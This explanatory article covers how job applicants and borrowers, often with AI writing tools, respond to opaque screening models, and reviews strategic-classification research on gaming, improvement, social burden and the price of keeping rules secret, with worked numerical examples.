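# When people and their AI agents optimize against opaque decision models

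## Who decides, who is judged, and what each side can see

Employers, lenders and insurers use software to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to and which claims to pay. A *decision model* is a rule or trained system whose output determines or influences such a decision. It can be as simple as a minimum exam grade or as complex as a large language model that scores résumés. The organization that deploys it is the *decision-maker*. People respond to decision models by changing what they submit, and many now have AI tools make the changes for them. As a result, a model may stop measuring what the decision-maker wanted to know, and the people it judges may lose some of their agency, meaning their ability to understand a decision, influence it by acts they endorse, and contest it.

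Most of the evidence comes from hiring, so a job application makes a good first case.

### One application, two AI tools

Someone applying for an entry-level marketing job can give a chatbot the job description and ask for a CV to match. *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (World Economic Forum, 2026) includes a typical prompt, which asks for a "confident but personable" tone. The chatbot returns a polished document in seconds. The applicant can see the posting, their own history and the finished draft, but not why the tool preferred one phrase to another or what the employer will reward. They also can't be sure that the employer is trying to fill the job. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, estimates that employers are not actively trying to fill 18–22% of posted jobs in a typical quarter, according to *The job application got faster. The job search got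 worse* (Walker, 2026).

Some applicants see much less than this. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Fortune (2026) that applicants can buy a tool for about $20 that automatically applies to every job on its platform. An earlier Fortune article (2025) relayed an account of applicants who arrived at interviews unsure what the employer did, because AI had applied for them.

The application then goes into the employer's applicant tracking system, a database for storing and sorting candidates. Software there pulls the name, contact details and other fields out of the résumé. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026) describes this step as data extraction rather than smart reading. Each fact or stretch of text that the decision model takes as input is a *feature*, such as a job title, a number of years or the wording of a skills list. The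 model turns the features into a score.

Employers use the score in different ways. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, confirmed that its Hiring Assistant narrows a large pool to the best matches but rejects nobody automatically. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports that at some British graduate employers, an automated threshold score determines who progresses. The difference may be small in practice, because a low rank works much like a rejection if a recruiter has time for only 30 of 300 applications.

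Recruiters see the top of a ranked list. They can't see how much of the text the applicant wrote, and they don't see whom the model ranked at the bottom unless they look. Walker reports that only 21% of recruiters in a Greenhouse survey were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified people. The vendor knows how it trained the model but may never learn how the people the model scored performed at work.

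An unsuccessful applicant receives a rejection email or no reply. They learn very little from either, since a weak record, a clumsy draft, a quirk of the scoring model and a job that never existed would all produce the same result. The employer learns even less, because it never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and validity

The *target* is what the decision-maker wants to know, such as whether an applicant can do the marketing job or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Nobody can observe the target at the time of the decision, so the decision-maker relies on a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to correlate with it. Features are proxies, as when a degree stands in for ability. The outcome that a builder trains the model to predict can also be a proxy. An employer without good records of job performance might train its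 model to predict which applicants past recruiters chose to interview, and hope that the recruiters chose well.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their goal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with school admissions. Studies have found that students' success correlates strongly with the number of books in their parents' home, so a school could in theory admit students by counting books. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know about the count can buy some that nobody will read. In an example with invented numbers, 50 of 100 applicants would do well at the school. Of those 50, 40 come from homes full of books, compared with 10 of the other 50. A rule that admits the children from these homes is right about 80 applicants, because it admits 40 who would do well and turns away 40 who wouldn't.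 If every family then buys enough books to qualify, without making any child a better student, the same rule admits everyone and is right about only 50. Hardt and colleagues call the parents' behavior *gaming*, stress that it need not be dishonest or against the rules, and model it as a game in which the school moves first and the families respond.

The book count was flawed even before anyone gamed it. *Predictive accuracy* is how often a model's output matches the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Validity* is how well the output reflects the target rather than something else. In the invented example, the count was 80% accurate at first, but it measured the household rather than the child. Two equally able children would get different answers if one child's parents bought books and the other's borrowed them from the library.

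A hiring model can have the same defect even when no one games it. Suppose an employer trains a model on ten years of its recruiters' decisions, and the model agrees with those recruiters on 90% of résumés it wasn't trained on. If the recruiters favored certain universities or a certain tone of voice, the model has learned to predict those preferences. Its vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but an employer would be wrong to treat the score as a measure of ability to do the job, and further testing against the same records would never reveal the mistake.

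To catch it, the employer would have to compare scores with how people later perform, and there is reason to doubt that many do. In December 2025, SHRM, a human resources (HR) professional body, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals about AI in their departments. Of these, 56% said their organizations have no formal way of checking whether the AI they pay for works. The most common measures among the rest included productivity and cost savings, and an employer can do well on both while picking the wrong people. Walker notes that about 49% of hiring managers told Greenhouse that AI had improved candidate quality, but they were reporting an impression.

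Rough outcome data also makes it hard to judge anyone's screening, because two measures of retention moved in opposite directions. Employ, another recruiting-software firm, reported that 84.6% of new hires in 2025 were still in their jobs after three months, down from 93.9% in 2024. But first-year turnover fell from 23.7% to 12.1% over the same period, according to HR Dive (2026).

### Three sources of opacity

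*Opacity* is a person's inability to know how a decision model turns features into a decision. In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell traced it to secrecy, people's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the models. The distinction is useful because a remedy can address one of these causes without addressing the others.

A vendor may choose to keep a model secret to protect its product, and a decision-maker may do so for fear that an open rule would invite gaming. Hardt and colleagues observe that people often cite gaming as a reason for secrecy, and they single out credit scoring as an area of concern. They doubt that secrecy lasts, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, but they allow that some models may need secrecy to perform well. Some employers don't disclose that they use a model at all. Greenhouse's chief people officer, Sharawn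 Tipton, says in Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* that 70% of job seekers were not told that AI was involved.

Disclosing a model's code and weights would end the secrecy, but most applicants couldn't use them. An employer's own staff can also be unsure how the model decides. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*, an article on a survey by the company Greenhouse, reports that a quarter of hiring managers say they screen applicants with AI, and 8% are unsure what the AI prioritizes. The vendor may never have told these unsure managers, or they may not have understood the explanation, but either way they are responsible for decisions without knowing the basis for them.

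Complexity makes a model opaque even to experts who can read its code. A large language model calculates a score using billions of numbers. Its builders can inspect every one and still be unable to say why changing "managed" to "led" moved a résumé up the list. A short rule that sets a minimum grade is not opaque in this way, even if its owner keeps it secret.

The applicant's own AI tool is opaque for the same reasons. Its vendor usually keeps the training data private, the applicant probably couldn't interpret the data, and the model is as complex as the employer's. Someone who has a chatbot rewrite their résumé is therefore using one model they can't inspect to try to satisfy another. If the new version gets them an interview, they don't know whether the tool brought out a real strength or happened to use words the scoring model favors, so they don't know what to do differently next time.

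### How many people use these tools

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell hiring software or résumé help. These companies benefit when the problem looks large, so their surveys deserve some caution.

Estimates of AI use among job applicants are at least close together. Fortune (2025) reported Greenhouse's finding that three in four US job seekers use AI to polish their applications. Greenhouse's *The AI trust tipping point* reports that 78% of candidates across the UK, Ireland and Germany use it to tailor CVs or applications. Past the Bots, which sells résumé checks, says 84% of job seekers used AI somewhere in their search, a figure apparently taken from a report by Workday, a large vendor of HR software. Greenhouse's latest US survey, *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report*, covered 1,200 job seekers, 219 recruiters and 446 hiring managers, which is a respectable sample of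 job seekers but a small one of recruiters.

Estimates of employers' use of AI in hiring vary widely. The consulting company Insight Global reported in 2025 that about 99% of hiring managers use AI in hiring, a figure that Burleigh repeats. Stoller (2026) writes in *Robots screening robots* that nearly 90% of companies screen candidates with AI, but gives no source. Resume Genius, which sells résumé tools, puts AI use among hiring managers at nearly 80%, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. SHRM puts AI use in recruiting at 27%.

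Much of the gap probably comes from what each survey asked. The broadest surveys count a manager who uses a chatbot to write a job posting or schedule an interview as an AI user. The numbers are much lower when the question is about screening. Greenhouse's 25% is close to SHRM's 27%, and 19% of hiring managers in the Resume Genius survey said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that humans set. In the same survey, 6% said they had AI that can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. The common impression that nearly every employer lets a model make the first cut therefore looks wrong, or at least premature.

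Applicants will still encounter these models more often than the 27% figure implies. SHRM found that 60% of extra-large organizations use AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones, and large employers handle far more applications. People also apply to many employers at once. This may explain how Greenhouse could find that 63% of US applicants have been interviewed by an AI system when most organizations still don't use AI in recruiting.

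### How application volumes have changed

Several hiring-software vendors publish counts of applications. Workday (2026) released its latest workforce report in October. Recruiting Headlines' *About that Surge in Job Applications* describes Ashby's data set, which covers more than 100 million applications over five years. Two figures from a third vendor, iCIMS, appear in iCIMS (2025) and in a release carried in BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals*. The longest series belongs to the UK's Institute of Student Employers (ISE), which does not sell hiring software and has collected data since 1991.

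| Who counted | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Median applicants per filled role | 58 (2025) | 69 (October 2026) | Past the Bots |
| Ashby | Applications per hire | about 100 (early 2021) | about 291 (2026 report) | Walker |
| Employ | Average applications per job | 207.2 (2024) | 257.6 (2025) | HR Dive |
| iCIMS | Average applicants per opening | 33 (October 2025) | 31 (spring 2026) | iCIMS, BioSpectrum Jobs |
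| Institute of Student Employers | Average applications per UK graduate vacancy | 86 (2022/3) | 140 (2025) | ISE |

The levels differ about ninefold, partly because the vendors serve different customers and count different things. A few famous employers can also pull an average far above the median. Greenhouse counts 2,539 applicants for every ten jobs, but Chait says most of them are chasing the same well-known companies (Royle, 2026, *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants*). The direction is clearer, since four of the five series rise. The exception is iCIMS, which reported that application volume dropped 10% in April 2026 even as job openings reached a twelve-month high.

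These counts don't show how much of the rise is due to AI. Applications per vacancy at UK graduate employers had already more than doubled, from 38 in 2002/3 to 86 in 2022/3, when chatbots that could write a decent CV had barely arrived. The later jump to 140 fits the AI explanation, but Tyler lists other causes alongside AI. Graduate vacancies fell by 8% last year, anxious candidates applied more widely, and employers that had relaxed their academic requirements drew larger pools. People send more applications when jobs are scarce, even without AI, and Burleigh notes that monthly hiring in the United States is near a ten-year low, excluding the pandemic.

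AI has made it easier to send each extra application. The employment platform Simplify reports that job hunters using it sent an average of 45 applications in May 2025, about double the 2024 monthly average of 22. Employers have not sped up to match. Past the Bots reports that Workday's time to fill a role has stayed at around 60 days. At a LinkedIn conference in 2026, Shapero complained about the number of applications, but also said that applicants now "look pretty similar" because their tools present each of them according to what the employer seems to want.

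## Changing one's features to pass a known rule

An applicant who tailors a CV to a job posting is responding to a guess about the employer's rule. *Strategic classification* is the branch of machine learning theory that studies such responses, and its basic model assumes that everyone can see the rule. Real applicants rarely can, but this simple case shows how the responses affect accuracy, and whom they harm, when everyone knows the rule.

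### The game and the best response

The general form of Hardt and colleagues' game between the school and the families has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury is the decision-maker. It knows how features vary across the population, what it costs to change them, and who is truly qualified. It publishes a classifier, a decision model that answers only yes or no. Contestant stands for the people being judged. Each of them sees the classifier and may change their features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). The classifier then accepts or rejects them based on their new features.

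Acceptance scores +1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person gains 2 by getting in. A person's *best response* is the set of features y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is the decision and c(x, y) is the cost of changing from their current features x to y. Someone who already passes changes nothing. Anyone else adopts the lowest-cost features that would pass, if that cost is less than 2. If it is 2 or more, they change nothing, because a partial change would still have a cost but wouldn't get them accepted.

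Jury wants to classify as many people correctly as possible. The correct label for each person depends on their original features, before they bought any extra books. Jury moves first and can foresee how people will respond, so it chooses the classifier that will be most accurate after they respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

The model makes strong assumptions about both players. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that the vast majority of this work assumes people respond optimally. The work also generally assumes that the decision-maker knows people's costs of changing their features. A further assumption is that people fully know the rule, which Podimata calls useful but far from the truth. Applicants who misjudge a cutoff do behave differently from those who know it.

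### A cutoff with numbers

Suppose an employer sees one score for each applicant, and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Applicants whose original score is at least 0 can do the job and the rest can't. Being accepted rather than rejected adds 2 to an applicant's utility, and each unit added to the score subtracts 1, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 2 units to pass.

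An employer that ignores this sets the cutoff at 0. Everyone who starts between −2 and 0 then moves up to 0 and passes. These unqualified people make up 47.7% of all applicants, and only the 2.3% who start below −2 fail.

A cutoff of 2 makes no errors, because the employer has set it above the true threshold of 0 by exactly the most that people are willing to fake. Someone who starts just above 0 will still raise their score to 2, and someone who starts below 0 won't. But about 95% of the qualified people start below 2, and they now have to raise their scores by 1.28 on average, even though those scores were already good enough. The unqualified no longer try to raise theirs.

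### How hard it is to find the best rule

Most decisions use more than one feature, and the difficulty of Jury's problem then depends on what it costs to change them. The problem is easy when the costs are *separable*, as Hardt and colleagues call it. In the simplest form of separable costs, every combination of features has a price, and a person who changes from one combination to another pays the difference. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

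Two combinations with the same price are equally easy to reach, so a classifier's effect depends only on the price of the cheapest combination it accepts. Jury can therefore replace even a very intricate classifier with a minimum price without losing accuracy. The algorithm takes a sample of people whose true qualifications Jury knows and computes the highest price each person could reach by spending 2. It tries each of these prices as the minimum, counts the mistakes that would remain after everyone in the sample responded, and returns the price that leaves the fewest. The algorithm runs quickly, and with enough examples it gets as close as Jury likes to the best achievable accuracy. In the numerical example, it would return a cutoff of about 2.

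The best achievable accuracy may still be poor. Under separable costs, no rule can do better than sorting people by the cost of their original features. If that cost is only weakly related to ability, even the optimal rule will often be wrong.

Often no single scale captures how hard it is for different people to change their features. An accountant can easily add a tax qualification and a nurse can't, while the reverse holds for a clinical certificate. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to combinations of several scales, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of scales. If difficulty can follow any pattern, they prove that even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. This holds even if Jury knows every person's true qualification.

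Even a rule that no small change would improve is hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, define a small change as switching the decision for one combination of features. They prove that finding a rule that no such switch improves is at least as hard as a large family of local search problems for which nobody has an efficient method.

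These worst-case results don't show that any actual employer faces a hard instance. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and they had misestimated the effort or money spammers needed to change their features, although they modeled the gaming rather than observing it. For an employer, missing information is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. To use the algorithm, an employer needs to know how much effort or money it takes applicants to change their features, which may shift with every new chatbot. The employer also needs a sample of people whose true ability is known, and has no such record for applicants it rejected.

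### What accuracy costs the qualified

The perfect cutoff of 2 looks less attractive to applicants. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this with a rule's *social burden*, the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to pass it. The average includes qualified people who pass without changing their features, so in the example it is 1.22 rather than 1.28.

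| Cutoff | Unqualified people accepted (share of all applicants) | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 0 |
| 1 | 34.1% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0% | 1.22 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever features that indicate a higher chance of success are always harder to reach. Any rule more accurate than the naive cutoff then also imposes a higher burden. They argue that a decision-maker should often choose a cutoff between the naive one and the most accurate one. A university might reasonably drop an admissions test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and improves its decisions only slightly. But the decision-maker doesn't bear the burden, so it has little reason to choose a less accurate rule unless someone gives it one.

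Lowering the cost of manipulation doesn't relieve the burden either. If AI tools cut the cost from 1 to 0.5 per unit for everyone, people could move up 4 units, and the employer could restore perfect accuracy by moving the cutoff to 4. The average burden on qualified applicants would then rise from 1.22 to 1.60, because they would need so many more units that their total cost would increase. As the cost per unit approaches zero, the burden approaches 2, the full value of acceptance.

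### When some people pay more than others

So far everyone has faced the same cost, but costs can differ between people. With the cutoff still at 2, someone whose cost is 2 per unit can move up only 1 unit, so the rule rejects qualified people who start between 0 and 1, about 68% of the qualified people with this cost. Someone whose cost is 0.5 per unit, perhaps because they have better AI help, can move up 4 units. Unqualified people with this lower cost pass if they start above −2, as they did under the naive rule.

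An employer that knew each person's cost could set a cutoff of 1 for the first group and 4 for the second, and judge everyone correctly. But Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, point out that decision-makers can seldom use different rules for different groups, especially when the law protects those groups. They prove that under any single cutoff worth considering, the only mistakes are accepting unqualified people from the low-cost group and rejecting qualified people from the high-cost group.

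A compromise cutoff doesn't help much when applicants pay different amounts to change their features. If half of them pay 0.5 per unit of change and half pay 2, a cutoff of either 1 or 4 misjudges about 25% of applicants. A cutoff of 2.5, halfway between, misjudges 43%, the most of any cutoff in that range. The employer does better by choosing 1 or 4 and accepting the errors in one group.

Costs in these models include money, time, know-how and how much a given expense hurts, so a $20 tool can be costlier for one person than for another. Hu and colleagues found that subsidizing the group with high costs can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the decision-maker.

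The running example shows how a subsidy can leave no applicant better off. Suppose the employer would rather not miss qualified people, so it sets the cutoff at 1, which is right for the group that pays 2 per unit. A subsidy then halves that group's cost. The employer can now raise the cutoff to 2 without losing any of the group's qualified members, and doing so keeps out a few more unqualified people from the other group. A subsidized applicant who starts at 0.5 used to pay 1 to pass and now pays 1.5, and one who starts at 1 used to pay nothing and now pays 1. The other group also pays more, and some of its members no longer get in.

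A group can lose out even without facing higher costs. Milli and colleagues show that a stricter cutoff also widens the gap in burden between groups when the qualified members of one group look worse on paper. In 301,536 US credit scores, they found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. In their calculations, raising the cutoff for a loan widened the gap in burden at every cost level they tried. The scores are real, but the cost of raising a score is assumed, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

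### Gaming and improvement

Some feature changes are real, although the discussion so far has treated them all as fake. *Improvement* means changing features through an action that also raises the target, whereas gaming, as with the unread books, gets a better decision without changing the target.

The difference can change which rule is better. Suppose that the only way to raise the score in the example is to study, and that studying makes people as able as their new scores imply. The cutoff of 0 then makes no errors, because the 47.7% who raised their scores to reach it have learned to do the job. The cutoff of 2 also makes no errors, but it leaves those same people unqualified, because reaching it would take more studying than it is worth to them. The employer can't tell from the scores alone whether people have become more able or have only raised their scores.

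Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can get people to improve rather than game it. In their main example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. A student can study, which raises both, or cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score. If only the test counts, cheating gains the most points. If the two scores are added together, the student studies, because an hour of study adds 4 points to the total and an hour of either shortcut adds 3.

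If a chatbot raises the yield of each shortcut to 5 points an hour, half an hour on each adds 2.5 points to each score. An hour of study adds less than that, so studying is no longer the best use of the hour, no matter how the teacher weights the two scores.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a rule can induce the effort the evaluator wants if and only if people can't get better features by shifting that effort into other actions. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher features can induce that effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. When no weighted sum works, a more complex formula won't help the teacher, who needs a new feature that the shortcuts don't improve, such as an oral exam. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies pass/fail decisions, where people put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability rather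 than always trying to raise their score.

Some responses to a known rule do harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child welfare tool that counted a family's use of food stamps and public housing as signs of risk. Such a tool could lead families to avoid help they need.

### Why the distinction requires causal knowledge

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the evaluator already knows which actions are worth encouraging, but often nobody does. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that screens applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Better engineers contribute more, which may be because contributing improves their skills or because good engineers enjoy contributing. The company's data could look the same either way, but rewarding contributions would produce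 better engineers only in the first case, and just more contributions in the second.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule produces as the average level of the target after people respond to the rule, minus the average level before. If the difference is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. Because this is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even when many individuals game it. Calculating it requires knowing what would have happened to the same people if they had changed their features, which a correlation doesn't show. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes from data, because any reliable method for designing such rules could also be used to work out which variables cause which.

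A rule can encourage improvement even if it uses a feature that isn't a cause of the target, so a decision-maker doesn't always need to avoid such features. A coding test score is an effect of skill, not a cause, yet a test can encourage people to learn if learning is the easiest way to do well. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule that uses only a non-causal feature produces improvement because of how hard the different changes are relative to one another. The result depends entirely on that relative difficulty. Once a chatbot can pass the coding test for a few cents, the same test with the same cutoff rewards gaming.

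### Rules that make improvement pay

Several papers from 2026 look for conditions under which people pass a rule through honest effort rather than gaming. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, separate features that cause the outcome from features that only correlate with it. In their lending example, income may affect whether a borrower repays, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect social background. They prove that a demanding rule based only on causal features can make no errors. Applicants whose repayment is in doubt have to raise their income to pass, which makes them borrowers who will repay. The rule stays accurate if people later become willing to do even more to pass, whereas a rule that also uses education can fail badly.

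This result depends on strong assumptions. Everyone in the doubtful range must be able to make enough real improvement to leave it, and the lender must know which features are causal. When chance also affects the outcome, the causal rule still has bounded error, but it loses any useful information the other features held.

Góis and colleagues also qualify the finding about social burden, which Milli and colleagues derived for features that don't affect the outcome. A stricter rule hurts people in the short run because fewer of them pass it. But someone who games their way into a mortgage may later lose the house, and if that loss is large enough, people can be better off on average under the stricter rule. A similar argument could apply to someone who talks their way into a job they can't do. Góis and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

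Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, allow for partial improvement, in which a higher score raises a person's chance of being qualified without guaranteeing it. With a single score, the best cutoff lies between the naive one and the one that treats all movement as fake. The naive cutoff is too low because people who climb to it stop where they have an even chance of being qualified, so about half of them will turn out to be unqualified. Shrivastava and colleagues also find that the stricter of these two cutoffs is the better approximation. Their model assumes that people who reach a given score by effort do as well as people who had it all along. That is plausible for coursework but plainly false for books that go unread, so the model depends on causal knowledge that Miller and colleagues say is hard to get.

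Repeated tests can also change the incentives. In a single test, people choose gaming whenever it takes less effort than improving their skill. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a ladder of tests with rising difficulty and rewards, on which people can move up or down. Skill mostly carries over from one round to the next, while the effects of gaming vanish, so people have to game again each round. Suppose a point of skill takes 3 units of effort to gain and loses a tenth of its value each round, while a point of gaming takes 2 units. Over two rounds, skill takes 3.3 units in total, including 0.3 to restore what was lost, and gaming takes 4.

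Huang and colleagues prove that if the tests get harder in small enough steps, a person who never games does better in the long run than one who never improves. With badly chosen steps, gaming can dominate and carry completely unqualified people to very high levels. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) also studies how to set targets that people can reach. This ladder of tests fits a career better than a hiring process, since an applicant has little time to learn between a résumé screen and an interview two weeks later. It also depends on gaming taking a fair amount of effort. If AI cut the effort of gaming a point to 0.2 per round, gaming would always take less effort than maintaining the skill.

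None of these papers tests its rules on real applicants. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes the whole literature as still far from applicable in real social settings, and the newer work gives little reason to revise that assessment.

### A tutor, a grammar checker and a forgotten fact

The definitions of gaming and improvement are clear enough in theory, but everyday help with an application strains them.

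Hu and colleagues use preparation for the SAT, a US college admissions test, as an example of gaming, though they acknowledge that courses also teach some of the material. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of testing hope to see some of these, such as working harder, but not cheating, and coaching falls in between. Tutors usually offer a mixture, so it makes more sense to classify each hour of tutoring than the tutor. Whether preparation counts as gaming also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Drilling someone in fast mental arithmetic is an improvement if the job is running a busy market stall, but it is gaming if they will be bookkeeping with software.

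A grammar checker is harder to classify. Accepting all its corrections makes the applicant no more able, so by the definition this is gaming. But Milli and colleagues give an example in which errors in a job application suggest carelessness in a native speaker and much less in a non-native speaker. Removing the errors then gives the employer a more accurate picture of a careful non-native speaker but a less accurate one of a careless native speaker. And if the new employee will have a grammar checker at work, the corrected text may be a better sample of what they will produce.

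The forgotten fact is the most awkward case. Suppose a chatbot asks the applicant for the marketing job about unpaid work, and they remember that they ran a charity's newsletter for two years. They add it and their score goes up. Their ability hasn't changed, so under Miller and colleagues' definition this is gaming, just as it would be if they had made the newsletter up. Hardt and colleagues' model can't represent the case, because in it the original features settle who is qualified. That is reasonable when the original feature is an honest exam score, but the first draft of a CV can't settle this, since it contains only what the applicant happened to think of.

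It therefore also helps to ask whether a change makes the features better or worse evidence of the target. The remembered newsletter makes them better evidence, but inventing one would make them worse. An employer that treats all AI tailoring as gaming and raises its cutoff to compensate will penalize applicants who never got the reminder and give too little weight to true information from those who did.

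Adding true information to applications can still distort the comparison between applicants. If only people with a good tool are reminded of their best work, equally able people without one will look weaker. The one-sided errors that Hu and colleagues describe could then arise even if every application were accurate.

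## When the rule is hidden

The usual argument for keeping a decision model secret is that people can't game a rule they don't know. This is true in the simplest case, where applicants know nothing about the rule and leave their scores alone. In the running example, anyone who scores at least 0 can do the job, so a secret cutoff of 0 makes no errors. A published cutoff has to be 2 to be as accurate, because people will raise their scores by up to 2 units to pass. Qualified applicants then have to raise their scores by an average of 1.22 units, whereas they pass the secret cutoff without raising them.

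Even when a rule stays secret, hiding it can discourage effort that would make people more able. Applicants have much less reason to study when an employer hides its cutoff than when the cutoff is published, because they don't know what the employer rewards.

Outsiders can also try to work out a secret rule, and some succeed. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months. He worked out the rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

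### Responding to a guess

The German project is one of the examples in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021), which models people who have partial knowledge of a hidden rule. Each person sees the features of some other applicants, such as friends, and the decisions they received. The person estimates the rule from these examples, then changes their own features as if the estimate were correct. The decision-maker doesn't know the estimate. It picks a rule that would work well if everyone could see it, such as the cutoff of 2, and keeps it secret, hoping that slightly wrong guesses will do only slight harm.

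The *price of opacity* is a rule's error when it is hidden minus its error when people can see it. If the price is positive, publishing the rule would make the decision-maker more accurate. To explain how large the price can get, Ghalme and colleagues define two sets. The *disagreement set* contains the features on which the true rule and people's estimate of it give different answers. The *enlargement set* contains the people who would get a different decision if they responded to the true rule rather than the estimate.

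Suppose the cutoff is 2 and everyone believes it is 1.9. The true rule and the estimate differ only for scores from 1.9 up to 2, where 0.6% of applicants start. But people who raise their scores stop as soon as they think they will pass, so everyone who starts between −0.1 and 1.9 moves to 1.9. Those who start between 1.9 and 2 stay where they are. More than half of all applicants end up in that band, and the employer rejects all of them. The qualified people who moved raised their scores by 1.19 on average without passing. Every qualified person who started between 0 and 2 is rejected but would have passed if they had known the cutoff, and the error rises from 0 to 47.7%.

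A better guess doesn't necessarily reduce the error. If everyone believes the cutoff is 1.99, the believed and actual rules disagree about only 0.05% of applicants, but the error is still 47.7%. Guessing too high causes much less error. If people believe the cutoff is 2.1, the error is 4.0%. Those who start between 0.1 and 2.1 raise their scores to 2.1 and pass, so the employer loses only the qualified people who start between 0 and 0.1 and give up because they think the cutoff is out of reach.

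| True cutoff | Believed cutoff | Applicants in the disagreement set | Error if public | Error if hidden | Price of opacity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.6% | 0% | 47.7% | +47.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.5% | 0% | 4.0% | +4.0 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 4.0% | 47.7% | 0% | −47.7 |

### When hiding the rule pays

The price in the last row of the table is negative. With a public cutoff of 0, unqualified people who start between −2 and 0 raise their scores and pass. If the cutoff is secret and they believe it is −0.1, none of them reaches 0, so they all fail, while all the qualified people pass without raising their scores. This misestimate is as small as the earlier one, but it removes all of the employer's errors.

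Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in the enlargement set would be accepted under the public rule but is rejected under the hidden one. In their model, secrecy therefore only adds rejections. Its price equals the share of applicants who are in the enlargement set and qualified, minus the share who are in the set and unqualified.

They also prove that the price is positive whenever the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the public rule's error. The public rule would wrongly accept every unqualified person in the set, so the set can't contain more unqualified people than the rule has errors. If the set is more than twice that size, most people in it must be qualified. The price can also be positive in other cases. It can stay negative even when people estimate the rule well, as it did in a simulation that mixed two bell curves centered on 0 and 1.

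In the cutoff example, hiding a cutoff of 0 can't reduce the employer's accuracy, because secrecy can shut out only unqualified people. A public cutoff of 2 makes no errors, so hiding it can't improve accuracy. Secrecy does harm when the cutoff is strict, because an employer raises its cutoff to 2 on the assumption that qualified people will see it and reach it, and they can't do so reliably when it is hidden.

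### Simulated borrowers with few connections

Ghalme and colleagues simulated the same bell curve and costs but gave each person their own estimate of the rule, based on 4 to 4,096 examples. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when people had few examples, and it leveled off at about 30 points once they had around 100. Their estimates were already very close to the true rule by about 30 examples.

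A second experiment drew on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. The model used six features, including available credit and length of credit history. Hiding the model lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw few examples and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. The loan requests were real, but the researchers calculated how borrowers would respond rather than observing it. The model predicted Prosper's own credit grade, not repayment, so accuracy here means agreement with another secret model.

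The harm fell mainly on borrowers with little information. When borrowers had few examples to learn from, the hidden rule turned down about half of the creditworthy people it would have approved if they had known it. The researchers also examined five borrowers in Prosper's social network, assuming that each could see the results of friends and of friends' friends. One would have been approved on her original features, but nearly all of her contacts had been denied, so she badly misjudged the rule and made changes that led to her own denial. Another had few contacts and wrongly concluded that trying for approval wasn't worthwhile. These five cases only illustrate how this happens, and the comparison between borrowers with many and few examples is stronger evidence that secrecy favors the well connected.

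### A field experiment in Kenya

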